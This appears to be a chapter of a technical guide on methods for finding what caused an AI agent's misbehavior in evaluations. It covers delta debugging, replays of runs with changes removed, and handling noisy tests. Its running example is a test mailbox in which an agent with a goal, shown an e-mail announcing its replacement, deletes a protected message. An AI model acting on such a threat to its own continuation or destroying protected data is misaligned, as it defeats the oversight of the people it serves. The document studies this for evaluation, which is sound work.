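The method comes from software testing. In July 1999 the developers of the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified, and they asked volunteers to simplify them by hand. *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) showed that a program could do this work. In the paper's case study, the browser crashed after 95 user actions on a page with 896 lines of HTML. The program reduced these to 3 actions and one line of HTML that were enough to crash the browser. *Simplifying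 and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) reports that this took 139 automatic tests and 35 minutes.

### The ddmin algorithm

Their algorithm, *ddmin*, needs a list of changes and a test that shows whether a given subset still produces the failure. It works as follows:

1. Split the current set into two parts of similar size.
2. Test each part by itself. If one still produces the failure, discard everything else and return to step 1 with that part.
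3. Otherwise, remove each part in turn and test what is left, which is called the part's complement. If the failure persists, discard the part for good and return to step 2 with the remaining parts.
4. If that doesn't work either, split the set into twice as many parts and return to step 2.
5. Stop when every part is a single change and no part can go.

Step 2 tests a small part of the list alone, which would eliminate most of the list at once if the failure still occurred, but the part probably lacks something the failure needs. Step 3 removes a small part and tests the rest. This eliminates less of the list, but the failure is more likely to still occur.

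Zeller and Hildebrandt give an example with eight changes in which the failure needs changes 1, 7 and 8 together. No half or quarter of the changes tested by itself causes the failure. The failure persists without 3 and 4, so the algorithm drops them, and then drops 5 and 6. It then tests single changes, drops 2 and can't remove anything else. This takes 19 different tests, although eight changes have 256 subsets.

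### What a 1-minimal set guarantees

The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single change makes the failure disappear. But removing two changes together might still leave a failure, and a different, smaller set might also produce one. Finding the smallest failing set can require testing every subset. Even checking that no smaller subset of a k-change result fails takes 2ᵏ − 2 tests.

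The guarantee is stronger if the failure is *monotone*, meaning that adding changes to a failing set never stops it from failing. In that case, no smaller subset of a 1-minimal set fails. If one did, we could add back all but one of the missing changes and the set would still fail, but 1-minimality rules out a failing set with just one change removed. The full list of changes may still contain other minimal failing sets.

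For n changes, ddmin needs at most n² + 3n tests. If one change causes the failure by itself, and every set containing it also fails, ddmin works as a binary search and needs at most 2 log₂ n tests. For 32 changes, these limits are 1,120 and 10 tests. Large results take many tests because the algorithm has to try removing each member. When Zeller and Hildebrandt shrank a million random characters that crashed the program FLEX, they reached 2,122 characters after 494 tests, then needed more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more. An evaluator whose tests each take dozens of agent runs would do better to stop early and report that the set may not be minimal.

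### Isolating one difference

A related algorithm, *dd*, keeps one set of changes that fails and one that passes. It removes changes from the first and adds changes to the second until it can't bring them any closer together. If every test clearly passes or fails, the two sets end up differing by a single change after about log₂ n tests.

Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* compares the two algorithms on a program that crashed a compiler. Minimizing the program took 731 tests, whereas isolating a two-character difference took 59. But after isolation, the programmer has to understand everything that the passing and failing versions have in common. With an agent, this common part can contain part of the explanation. If dd ends with a passing environment that contains the goal and a failing one that also contains the replacement e-mail, it would be misleading to blame the e-mail for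 the deletion without mentioning the goal. The two environments are still a good pair for comparing transcripts, because they differ by only one e-mail.

### Applying ddmin to the mailbox

A program that crashes on a given input usually crashes every time, but an agent misbehaves in some share of runs. The test therefore becomes whether the misbehavior rate is at least t, a threshold the evaluator chooses beforehand.

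In the mailbox, A is the replacement e-mail, B the goal, C the broken archive tool and D the filler. Suppose for now that the evaluator can measure rates exactly, and that t = 0.3. If she first splits the changes into {A, B} and {C, D}, the algorithm discards C and D because {A, B} has a rate of 0.60. A alone and B alone both have a rate of 0, so the search ends with {A, B}.

If she lists the changes in another order, the first split might be {A, C} and {B, D}. The set {A, C} has a rate of 0.40, also above the threshold, so the algorithm discards B and D. A alone has a rate of 0 and C alone has a rate of 0.40, so the search ends with {C}. Both answers are correct, and which one she gets depends on the order of the list.

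With t = 0.5, the second split leads to {A, B} as well, but only after ten tests:

| Changes present | Rate | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.40 | Nothing yet |
| B and D | 0 | Splits further |
| Each change alone (four tests) | 0.40 for C, 0 for the others | Starts removing single changes |
| B, C and D | 0.40 | Keeps A |
| A, B and D | 0.60 | Discards C |
| A and D | 0 | Keeps B |
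| A and B | 0.60 | Discards D and stops |

The threshold determines which minimal sets exist at all:

| Threshold t | Minimal failing sets |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.40 | {A, B} and {C} |
| Above 0.40, up to 0.60 | {A, B} |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.76 | {A, B, C} |
| Above 0.76 | None |

With a high threshold t, the algorithm finds the changes needed to reproduce nearly the full rate of misbehavior, while with a low one it finds changes that are enough to cause a substantial amount. The evaluator should report t and the rate in the clean environment along with the set, since a threshold below the clean rate would let the algorithm remove every change.

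ddmin is inefficient for four changes. Ten tests of 50 runs each take 500 runs, while the full factorial design in the previous section took 208 and also measured the interactions. ddmin becomes worthwhile when there are dozens of changes and only a few matter.

### Searching for the other sets

A minimal failing set is one sufficient explanation of the failure, but there may be others that it leaves out. The web page that crashed Mozilla contained several menus of the kind that caused the crash, and ddmin returned only one of them.

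Zeller and Hildebrandt expected programmers to fix the first cause and then run the search again. They did something similar with the compiler, where turning on 31 optional settings together prevented the crash. The algorithm found one setting that prevented it in 7 tests. They took that setting off the list, searched again and found a second, also in 7 tests. Turning on the remaining 29 together didn't prevent the crash, so they stopped.

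The mailbox evaluator can do the same without waiting for a repair. After finding {A, B} with t = 0.3, she removes both changes from the full environment. The rate with C and D is 0.40, which is still above t, so there is another minimal set, and a second search finds {C}. After she removes C too, only the filler remains and the rate is 0. At t = 0.5 she would have stopped after the first set, because 0.40 is below the threshold. She should therefore compare the remaining rate with the clean environment's rate as well as with t.

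Removing the whole set can miss other minimal failing sets that overlap with it. If {A, B} and {A, E} were both minimal failing sets, removing A and B would also disable {A, E}. A complete search removes one member at a time and follows each choice as a separate branch. In the mailbox example, one branch removes A, finds {C}, removes C and stops. The other does the same starting with B. The changes removed along each branch, {A, C} and {B, C}, are the joint causes under Halpern's modified definition. The number of branches grows quickly with the size and number of sets, so an evaluator with many changes may have to use the quicker method of removing whole sets.

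### When the test is noisy

An evaluator can only estimate a misbehavior rate, so every test can be wrong. If each of 20 tests has a 5% chance of error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The algorithm never restores a change it has discarded, so it can't correct an error.

Errors are most likely when a rate is close to the threshold. With 50 runs per test and t = 0.3, there is about a 5% chance that the broken tool, whose true rate is 0.40, will produce fewer than 15 deletions and appear harmless. At t = 0.5, there is about a 10% chance that {A, C} will reach 25 deletions and appear to qualify. The second mistake is worse because the algorithm would then discard the goal, probably find that neither A nor C is enough alone, and return {A, C}. That set's true rate is below the threshold, and it includes an e-mail that has no effect without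 the goal. Wrongly deciding that a set is harmless often only adds tests, though it can also leave an unnecessary change in the result.

The usual remedy is to repeat each test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) does this for physical systems controlled by software, whose simulations can give different results each time. It replaces the single test with repeated runs and a statistical check, and its basic version validates every candidate before continuing. The paper covers randomness from both the system's algorithms and the infrastructure that runs it. Agents have the same two sources of randomness, because the model samples its words and the servers add variation.

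*Sequential testing* saves runs by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the evaluator picks a low deletion rate, say 0.10, and a high one, say 0.40. She keeps a running score, adding ln(0.40/0.10) = 1.39 for each run with a deletion and subtracting ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.41 for each run without one. For error rates of about 5%, she stops when the score reaches 2.94 or −2.94. Three deletions in a row are enough to decide that the agent still misbehaves with a given set of changes, and eight clean runs in a row are enough to decide that it doesn't. Many candidate sets in the mailbox have a rate of 0, so each would take 8 runs instead of 50. If the true rate is between 0.10 and 0.40, the test could give either answer.

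To keep the chance of any mistake in 20 tests below 5%, she needs an error rate of about 0.25% per test. This moves the limits to about 6 and −6, so the shortest sequences become 5 deletions or 15 clean runs. Each test takes about twice as many runs, but errors are 20 times rarer.

Whatever test the investigator uses, she should check the final set with new runs. The runs that led her to accept the set tend to overstate how often it causes the misbehavior, because she is more likely to accept a set when chance raises the number of failures. A set of k changes requires k + 1 new batches of runs, one with the full set and one with each change removed in turn.

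### Making better guesses about what to remove

Running fewer tests costs less and leaves fewer chances for error. *Probabilistic delta debugging* (ProbDD) estimates the probability that each change belongs to the final set. It removes the group with the largest expected gain, which is the number of changes in the group multiplied by the probability that none of them belongs to that set. If eight changes each have a probability of 0.2, removing four has an expected gain of 4 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.64, compared with 0.8 for removing one. If the failure disappears, the algorithm puts the group back and raises its members' probabilities.

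*Weighted* versions also consider size. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *WDD*, point out that ddmin divides a list by the number of items, even when one item is far longer than another. In one case it treated a part with 8,752 tokens and a part with 5 as equals. Their version makes the parts similar in length, since a longer part is more likely to contain something the failure needs. On a program that crashed a compiler, divided into eight pieces, all the methods found the same five pieces:

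| Method | Tests |
|---|---|
| ddmin | 30 |
| Weighted ddmin | 26 |
| ProbDD | 15 |
| Weighted ProbDD | 11 |

In an agent's environment, a change's length is a doubtful guide to whether it contributes to the failure. The filler could be the longest change in the mailbox and have no effect, while a goal can fit in one sentence. An evaluator could instead base ProbDD's starting probabilities on earlier experiments, such as a regression on randomly assigned changes. But ProbDD doesn't allow for noisy tests. Once removing a single change stops the failure, the algorithm sets that change's probability to 1 and never tries to remove it again. One unlucky test can therefore leave an irrelevant change in the result, so each test still needs enough runs to make this unlikely.

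### Keeping the environment coherent

Removing parts of an environment can make the rest incoherent. If the evaluator removes a file but leaves an e-mail asking the agent to read it, the agent may behave strangely because the file is missing. Similarly, when Zeller and Hildebrandt removed single characters from a C program, many of the results were not valid programs.

The algorithm therefore allows a third outcome, *unresolved*, for tests that show neither the original failure nor normal behavior. The mailbox evaluator can use it when a tool has no description or a reply has lost the message it answers. The algorithm doesn't accept an unresolved set of changes as a smaller failure, so these sets slow the search but don't make its result wrong.

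It is better to avoid producing invalid candidates. *Hierarchical delta debugging* arranges the input as a tree and reduces it level by level, starting with the largest pieces. Perses, a later tool, also uses the programming language's grammar so that every candidate is a valid program. For an agent, the levels could be whole e-mail threads, then messages, then paragraphs. Items that depend on one another, such as a tool and its instructions, could form a single unit. Starting with the largest pieces also saves tests, because one early test can remove a whole thread.

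### Changes that cancel each other

Zeller describes a program that crashes when an HTML tag opens and never closes. The input opens and closes tag A, then opens tag B but never closes it. If ddmin splits the input just after the opening of A, the first piece crashes the program and becomes the answer. But A didn't cause the original crash, because the full input closes it.

The same problem could arise in a mailbox. Suppose one e-mail announces the agent's replacement, a later one cancels it, and the agent deletes the message only because of the broken tool. A split that separates the two e-mails could leave the announcement together with the goal. The search would then return a threat that was not in force in the original environment. The evaluator can reduce this risk by treating an announcement and its cancellation as one change. She can also remove a member of the set she found from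 the full environment. If the deletion rate stays the same, the set may have had no influence there.

Harmful changes can also interfere with each other. In *Workerville*, the simulated workplace from the previous section, two of the harmful conditions together produced more misbehavior than all three. If the threshold for failure lay between those two rates, the full set would not count as failing and the search could not begin, even though the smaller set would fail. Where such effects are likely, the evaluator should also test some small combinations directly.

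### Drifting to a different failure

The search preserves only what the outcome check measures, which may be less than the evaluator intended. Zeller and Hildebrandt fed 1,000 random characters to NROFF, a program that formats documents, and it crashed. When their test accepted any crash, ddmin reduced the input to 2 characters, which triggered a different bug from the original input. When the crash also had to happen at the same place in the code, reached through the same sequence of function calls, 60 characters remained.

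The mailbox search that ended at {C} may have drifted in the same way. If the agent in the original run deleted the message because of its goal, before trying to archive anything, then the broken tool causes a different failure with the same visible result. A stricter check would count only deletions before the first attempt to archive. Under that check, {C} has a rate of 0, and {A, B} is the only minimal set for any threshold it can reach.

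The check can also be too strict. Zeller and Hildebrandt note that a more precise check always makes the result larger, since only the complete original input reproduces every detail of the failure. If the agent had opened the filler e-mails, for example, a check that required the same sequence of tool calls would count them as necessary to the failure. A reasonable check specifies the harmful act, its target and perhaps the stage of the run, and allows everything else to vary.

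### Minimizing the inputs of language models

Researchers applied delta debugging to neural networks before today's language models, and showed that it can reveal when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (Suneja, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) studied networks trained to detect security flaws in code. The researchers shrank each program for as long as the network still called it vulnerable, then used a separate tool to check whether the flaw was still there, and often it was gone. The networks' recall, the share of vulnerable programs they detected, fell from the high 90s to below 60% when the researchers counted only cases where the minimal program still contained the original flaw.

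The closest match to the problem of misbehavior is *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies needless refusals, where a model rejects a harmless request because it looks dangerous. *DDOR* uses ddmin to find the words responsible. For example, in a question about how to kill a Python process running in the background, the search isolates the word "kill". The model answers when "kill" is replaced with "terminate".

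They adapted the algorithm in three ways. It first removes whole sentences, and splits the text into words only when one sentence is left. It tests only what remains after each removal, and skips testing the small parts alone. A small language model classifies each response as a refusal or not. On 400 responses, this model disagreed with the majority view of three experts 6 times, each time by calling a response a refusal when it wasn't.

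The search took few calls, averaging 10.57 per prompt across six models on XSTest, a set of short questions, and 17.66 on the longer prompts of OR-Bench. But it tested each candidate only once, at temperature 0, and hosted models can vary even at that setting. The judge could also make a mistake on any call. If the 6 mistakes in 400 were typical of the search, and independent, nearly a quarter of searches with 18 calls would include at least one. Some of the fragments are also barely English, such as "creating a duplicate ethical?", so the model may have refused them for a different reason than the full prompt.

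Zhou, Zhang and colleagues are careful about this. They say that a prompt may have several minimal triggers, of which they report one, and that a fragment may cause a refusal by a different mechanism from the original. They call the result a minimal sufficient trigger and not a unique root cause. Two of their results support this caution:

- Rewriting only the trigger ended the refusal in 86.41% of cases on XSTest but only 51.96% on OR-Bench, where the prompts are about twice as long. Rewriting the whole prompt worked 11.92 percentage points more often on OR-Bench. The researchers attribute the gap to other triggers left in the text.
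- When they built new, harmless prompts around a single trigger, the model Qwen3-30B refused only 29.55% of them. With two triggers the figure was 37.91%, and with three it was 31.12%. A fragment that is enough to cause a refusal by itself is often not enough inside a longer request, where the context can make its meaning harmless.

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened the worked examples in a prompt while requiring six models to keep producing the same logical formulas. They removed 65.3% of the characters on average, with a range from 38.4% to 87.3%. The models' output depended more on the labels and formulas than on the ordinary prose. The researchers evaluated each match a second time and marked it unresolved if the output changed. A second check helps, but it isn't enough for an agent that misbehaves at random, because a set of changes that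 produces the behavior in half of runs would still pass both checks a quarter of the time.

### How little work there is on agents

Very few researchers have used delta debugging on an agent's environment, and there appears to be no published study that shrinks a set of injected changes to explain an agent's misbehavior.

The nearest work is *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shortens the descriptions of agent skills. Skills are packages of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them, and the agent chooses one by reading its description. *SkillReducer* divides each description into clauses and uses ddmin to find the ones the agent needs to choose correctly. Running the real agent for every test would be slow, so a model simulates the choice in about two seconds by picking the right skill from a list that includes four similar ones and one written to be confusing.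 *SkillReducer* then tests the shortened description in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If the agent no longer chooses the skill, it restores up to three deleted clauses, and if that fails, it keeps the original text. Descriptions became 48% shorter on average.

Their two-stage design was meant to save tokens, but it would also suit an evaluator whose runs take hours. She could search with a short simulation of the decision and confirm the result in the full environment. The simulation would have to reproduce the misbehavior at a similar rate. Restoring clauses would correct only one kind of error. If the agent misbehaved for a reason specific to the simulation, the search could head toward the wrong set from the start.

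Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also tested Aider, a coding agent, running on GPT-5-mini. It refused 191 of 482 harmless programming requests built from known triggers, and rewriting the triggers fixed 121 of those refusals. They shrank only the text of requests, not the agent's files, tools or messages.

Other tools for diagnosing agents look for causes without shrinking the environment. *ProbeAgent* (2026) collected 1,244 explained failures from 22 agent configurations. It builds new tests that change a task's context but keep the suspected cause of the failure, then checks whether the agent makes the same mistake. This could complement ddmin, since a set of changes that still produces the misbehavior in a different mailbox is a more convincing explanation than one that does so only in the original. *CausalFlow* (2026) alters single steps of a failed run, reruns the rest and looks for the smallest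 repair that makes the run succeed.

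## Replaying one run with a change removed

Factorial designs and delta debugging start every run from the beginning, so they measure what the injected changes do in general. To explain one particular failure, an evaluator can use a *counterfactual replay*, which means going back to a point partway through that run, removing a change and letting the same agent continue. The replay keeps everything the agent had already seen and done, so it may reveal which trigger caused the failure.

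Take a mailbox run in which the agent tried the broken archive tool early, got an error and moved on without deleting anything. It then opened the replacement e-mail and deleted the protected message. To test the e-mail, the evaluator does the following:

1. Restore the agent's history and the environment to the point just before the agent met the e-mail.
2. Remove the e-mail, or put in the substitute she chose beforehand.
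3. Let the same agent continue to the end with fresh random draws. Repeat from step 1 until there are k continuations.
4. Restore the same point k more times and let the agent continue with nothing altered. These are the placebo continuations.
5. Apply the outcome check to both groups and subtract one misbehavior rate from the other.

Suppose k is 50. The agent has already ignored the broken tool in this run, so only the goal and the threat together can still trigger a deletion. The evaluator would expect about 30 deletions in the placebo continuations (a 95% interval of 46% to 72%) and none in those without the e-mail (0% to 7%). Comparing whole runs would have given deletion rates of 76% with the e-mail and 40% without it, because the broken tool triggers deletions in some of those runs. The replay describes the circumstances of this run much better, but it still compares rates and can't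 prove that the agent would have kept the message in the original run if the e-mail had been absent.

The agent may see a change earlier than the evaluator thinks. If the inbox listing showed the subject line "Your replacement starts Friday", she has to restore the run to a point before the listing. The goal is in the system prompt from the first step, so a replay without it is a new run. Overdetermination is still a problem too. If the agent had not yet tried the archive tool, the tool could still trigger the misbehavior after the e-mail is removed, so she would also need to replay the run with both changes removed.

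### Why the unaltered replay matters

A failed run often goes better on a second try even if nobody fixes anything. Without placebo continuations, the evaluator would credit the improvement to whatever she removed.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how large this improvement can be. They gave 13 language models the full transcripts of failed runs and asked each model to name one step and one replacement action. They restored the environment to the state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue. Their score is

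causal repair = (successes after the replacement − successes after the original action) / k

with k = 5 continuations of each kind. An evaluator who removes an injected change can use the same formula, counting misbehavior in place of success and reversing the sign.

The runs took place in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. The simulation is deterministic, so Canale and Soulis could restore a state by repeating the recorded actions, and they checked that every observation matched the original byte for byte. They kept only stable failures, those where the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and succeeded in at most one of five placebo continuations from just before its first irreversible action. This left 62 failures.

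Replaying the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step led to success in 27.7% of continuations. Subtracting the placebo success rate reduced this apparent repair to −0.6 points, effectively zero. The best model, Grok 4.7, had a success rate of 55.8% and a causal repair of 51.3 points (interval 40 to 63), so the agent recovered by itself only about 4.5% of the time at the steps Grok chose. Because the chance of recovery depends so much on the step, placebo continuations have to start from the same step as the altered ones.

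The scores do not show which model is best. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after Holm's correction, and Anthropic's models ran below their highest reasoning setting. One of them gained 15.2 points when Canale and Soulis raised its setting.

Five continuations are also too few for a firm claim about a single run. In one run, nine models chose to rewrite an e-mail to a customer at step 43. Seven of the nine corrections led to success in 5 of 5 continuations, compared with 1 of 5 for the placebo. But the true success rate could be as low as 57% after 5 of 5 successes, and as high as 62% after 1 of 5. Averaging over 62 failures makes up for the small samples, but an evaluator with only one failure has to run more continuations. She needs about 29 in each group to reliably detect a fall from 0.76 to 0.40, the same number as with whole runs.

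A high score shows that a correction works, but it doesn't show where the failure began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund can rescue the run. When they forced one model to correct the final step of every run, it still achieved a repair of 28.1 points, compared with 45.2 when it could choose the step.

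Experiments on ordinary conversations show the same need for a placebo. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2027) took 237 conversations that had gone badly, replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model rewrite its later replies, keeping the user's messages the same. Scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.148 compared with the recorded conversations. For 40 conversations with one model, they also replayed the conversation unedited, and scores were 0.085 higher with the edit than without it. Because the 237 conversations were selected for having gone badly, a second attempt would probably have gone somewhat better even without the edit. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure that effect, since they come from different sets of conversations.

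The effects of some single edits were also unstable. For each of 60 conversations, the researchers took the edit with the largest effect and repeated it twice at temperature 0. Only 43 of the 60 edits gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times.

### Changing what the agent sees or changing the world

Suppose the mailbox agent read the replacement e-mail at step 5, then copied some messages into a new folder, and at step 9 decided to delete the protected message. The evaluator could restore the run to step 9 and delete the replacement e-mail from the agent's history. The agent would no longer see it there, but the new folder would still exist, and a mailbox search could return the e-mail again. She could instead restore the run to step 4 and remove the e-mail from the mailbox itself.

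According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, editing the history while leaving the world alone estimates a *controlled direct effect*, the influence of what the agent is shown given the current state of the world, while the *total effect* includes everything the agent did because of the e-mail. To estimate the total effect, the evaluator has to go back to before the event or edit both the history and the world. Editing only the history can also create a situation that would never arise naturally, such as a folder that nobody seems to have made, and the agent may react to the mismatch.

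The evaluator needs the total effect to learn whether an injected change led to the failure by any route. The direct effect is useful for narrower checks, such as whether the agent was still responding to the threat when it made its decision.

Changes to the environment can greatly affect an agent's performance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE*, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in a row. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when the agents had to continue from their own earlier work.

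Pakhomov and Nijkamp also distinguish four ways of editing a history:

| Edit | Example in the mailbox |
|---|---|
| Repair an error | Change the archive tool's error message to a success message |
| Keep the text and change its apparent source | Present the replacement announcement as a tool result |
| Swap in inert text of the same length | Replace the announcement with a lunch menu |
| Add an error, an outdated value or a summary | Insert a summary that omits the instruction to keep the message |

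Changing the apparent source of a claim can greatly affect how a model responds to it. In one experiment, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or stored memory than when it appeared as their own earlier thought.

Making the replacement text as long as the original rules out a shorter history as the only reason the agent behaved differently. In 264 conversations, Li, Fu and colleagues replaced all of the model's earlier replies with neutral text. Scores rose by 0.069 when the neutral text was short and by 0.068 when it was about as long as the original.

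Summer Yue attributed the deletion of her e-mail to compaction, which she said had lost her instruction. Inserting a summary could test this explanation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment of this kind at 590 points where an agent's history had been compressed. At each point, they continued the run three to five times from the new summary and three to five times from a less compressed history.

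### Causal Agent Replay

Shah designed Causal Agent Replay to find the step that settled a failure. It offers five interventions at any step:

- **Resample:** let the agent choose its action again from the same state.
- **Action:** force a particular action.
- **Observation:** replace what a tool returned.
- **Context:** edit the history.
- **Policy:** switch to a different model from that step on.

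The observation and context interventions can remove an injected change. Resampling leaves the environment as it was, so it can locate an important step but can't identify which change mattered at that step.

Resampling can make any early step look important, even one that had no influence, because the agent also makes every later choice again. Suppose the mailbox agent opened a filler e-mail at step 2, decided to delete the message at step 9 and deleted it at step 10. If the evaluator resamples step 2, the message now survives in 24% of continuations, so opening the filler e-mail appears to have contributed to the deletion. In fact, the message survives because the agent sometimes decides differently at step 9.

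To solve this, Shah looks for the *point of commitment*, the latest step where resampling still has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero. Resampling step 10 doesn't change the outcome, because the agent has already decided what to do. Resampling step 9 does change it, and no later step can account for this, so step 9 is the point of commitment. With too few continuations, the interval for a weak late effect will include zero, and the rule will pick an earlier step.

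Shah tested the method on two synthetic models with known answers. In one, the middle of three steps was decisive, and the rule correctly identified it. In the other, the run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. Each had a 0.3 chance of going wrong when resampled, so resampling both lowered the failure rate from 1 to 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. Resampling the earlier step had the same effect, because the agent then had to choose the later step again too. Resampling only the later step had an effect of 0.70, so the two separate effects added up to 1.61, far more than the total. The Shapley estimates for the two steps were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.455 each.

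These tests show that the calculations work when every assumption holds. Shah did not test whether the method finds the right step in real agents' failures, and the demonstrations used simulated tools without lasting side effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that Shah's software can measure how often a replay repeats the recorded actions, but Shah's paper doesn't report that figure.

### Holding later randomness fixed

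Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows with a chain of four steps how badly resampling can mislead. Each step has a value of 0 or 1:

- Step 0 is a coin flip with no influence on anything.
- Step 1 is a coin flip that represents retrieving a document.
- Step 2 is another coin flip with no influence.
- Step 3 is a tool call. It copies step 1 with probability 0.9 and does the opposite otherwise.

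The outcome is y = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₃, where a₁ and a₃ are the values of steps 1 and 3. In the recorded run the four values were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so y was 1.

If we resample step 0 and everything after it, the retrieval again has a 50% chance of going either way, and the average outcome falls to 0.5, an effect of −0.50. Resampling the retrieval itself gives the same result, so the inert step and the decisive one have identical measured effects. Mahale proves that this happens for every possible recorded run of the chain, so running more continuations can't show which step is decisive.

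We can solve this with *common random numbers*, an established technique from simulation. We resample one step and reuse the recorded run's random draw at each later step. After a new coin flip at step 0, the retrieval still comes out as 1 and the tool call still copies it, so the effect is exactly 0. After a new coin flip at step 1, the tool call copies the new value, so the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal chance and the effect is still −0.50.

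| Step | Later steps chosen afresh | Later randomness held fixed | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2, inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The *direct effect* is the part that remains when we force every later step to repeat its recorded action. With the tool call fixed at 1, a new coin flip for the retrieval gives an average outcome of 0.75, so the retrieval's direct effect is −0.25. The *mediated effect* is the part that comes from changing what the agent does later. Direct effects can depend on unlikely events. When the retrieval changes to 0 here, we still hold the tool call at 1, which the agent would then choose only one time in ten.

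It is clearer to report the direct and mediated effects separately than to give the mediated effect as a percentage of the total, because the two can have opposite signs. For example, a retrieved document might support approving a request while also causing a later check to raise a flag. In one of Mahale's examples, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, so the total is +0.30 and the mediated "share" would be 133%.

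Mahale also applied Shah's rule to 60 simulated runs of the chain. The rule picked the tool call every time, but with common random numbers, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of the 60. Mahale considers neither answer wrong. Shah's rule finds the step where the outcome became inevitable, while common random numbers find the step whose own action most affected the outcome. The retrieval is the more useful answer for tracing a failure back to an injected change, because outside information entered the run there.

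### Why a zero doesn't prove a step harmless

In about one run in ten, the tool call takes the opposite value to the retrieval. If we hold that random draw fixed, the outcome is 0.5a₁ + 0.5(1 − a₁) = 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns. The retrieval's direct effect is 0.25 in size, but its effect through the tool call cancels it, so the total effect is exactly zero. Rerunning the later steps with new random draws doesn't reveal the problem either, because the average outcome is also 0.5. Exact cancellation requires the two routes to have equal weight, and it disappeared when Mahale changed the weights.

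Resampling a step can also show zero influence because the agent always makes the same choice. If the tool call copied the retrieval every time, resampling the call would never produce a different action, however important that action was. Evaluators should therefore report how often resampling changed the action. If it never did, they have not measured the step's influence and need to force a different action to do so.

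The measured effect is also zero when the misbehavior is overdetermined, meaning that more than one change was enough on its own to cause it. If both mailbox triggers fired and we hold the random draws fixed, the deletion still happens when we remove only the replacement e-mail.

### Sharing random draws between two runs

Mahale tested these methods on synthetic models, and they are harder to apply to language models. Reusing a random number doesn't guarantee the same choice once the agent's history has changed. Suppose the agent is choosing between three words:

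| Word | Original probability | Random numbers that select it | New probability | Random numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| archive | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| delete | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| ask | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 to 1 |

The probability of "delete" is the same in both runs, but a random number of 0.75 selects "delete" in the original run and "ask" in the altered one. The two runs choose the same word 80% of the time. *Maximal coupling*, a different way of sharing randomness, achieves the highest possible agreement. To calculate it, take the smaller of each word's two probabilities and add them up, which here gives 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, or 90%.

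The difference is large with realistic vocabularies. Mahale compared distributions whose highest possible agreement was 82%. With vocabularies of up to 100,000 words, reusing the random number gave as little as 0.44% agreement, while maximal coupling stayed at 82%. But maximal coupling needs all the probabilities from both runs, which takes an extra calculation at each step, and the server must reproduce its calculations exactly. With most hosted models, evaluators will have to generate the later steps afresh and compare the rates with those from a placebo.

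### Other systems that replay failed runs

Several other systems use replay to find or repair an agent's mistakes. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes AgenTracer, which uses replays and deliberately inserted faults to train a small model to locate failures. *DoVer* (2025) tests a proposed cause by intervening. REFLECT tests a suspected error by sending the agent a correction, and *CausalFlow* looks for the smallest correction that works.

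| System | What it alters | Does the agent really run again? |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | Swaps an action for a correct one, or inserts a fault | Yes, but from the start, so the earlier part can also change |
| *DoVer* | Edits a plan or message at a saved checkpoint | Yes, from the checkpoint |
| *CausalFlow* | Replaces one step with a correction written by a model | Only on programming tasks |
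| REFLECT | Adds a repair message to a recorded conversation | Yes, but its developers don't explain how they restore the state |

For its three other groups of tasks (arithmetic, web search and medical browsing), *CausalFlow* uses a model to predict whether the corrected run would succeed. These predictions are the basis for 354 of the 555 repairs it reports. It also counts a step as responsible if any one of three corrections works, without comparing them with a placebo. If each replay had a 20% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one of three would succeed 49% of the time. REFLECT includes placebo corrections and corrections at the wrong step, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that it runs them at a temperature of 0.2 and the real corrections at 0. The temperature could therefore explain part of any difference between their results.

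All four systems mainly alter what the agent did or what someone told it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a broken tool mattered still has to repair the tool and run the agent again.

### Comparing two environments

*Counterfactual debugging* starts from differences between environments. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies trained game-playing and robot-control programs that do well in a simulation but worse in the real environment. In one test, a program scored 21 points in the video game Pong, but only 15 when the screen went black at 15 random moments. Just two of the blackouts caused the drop. One came at step 536, and the program lost the point at step 600.

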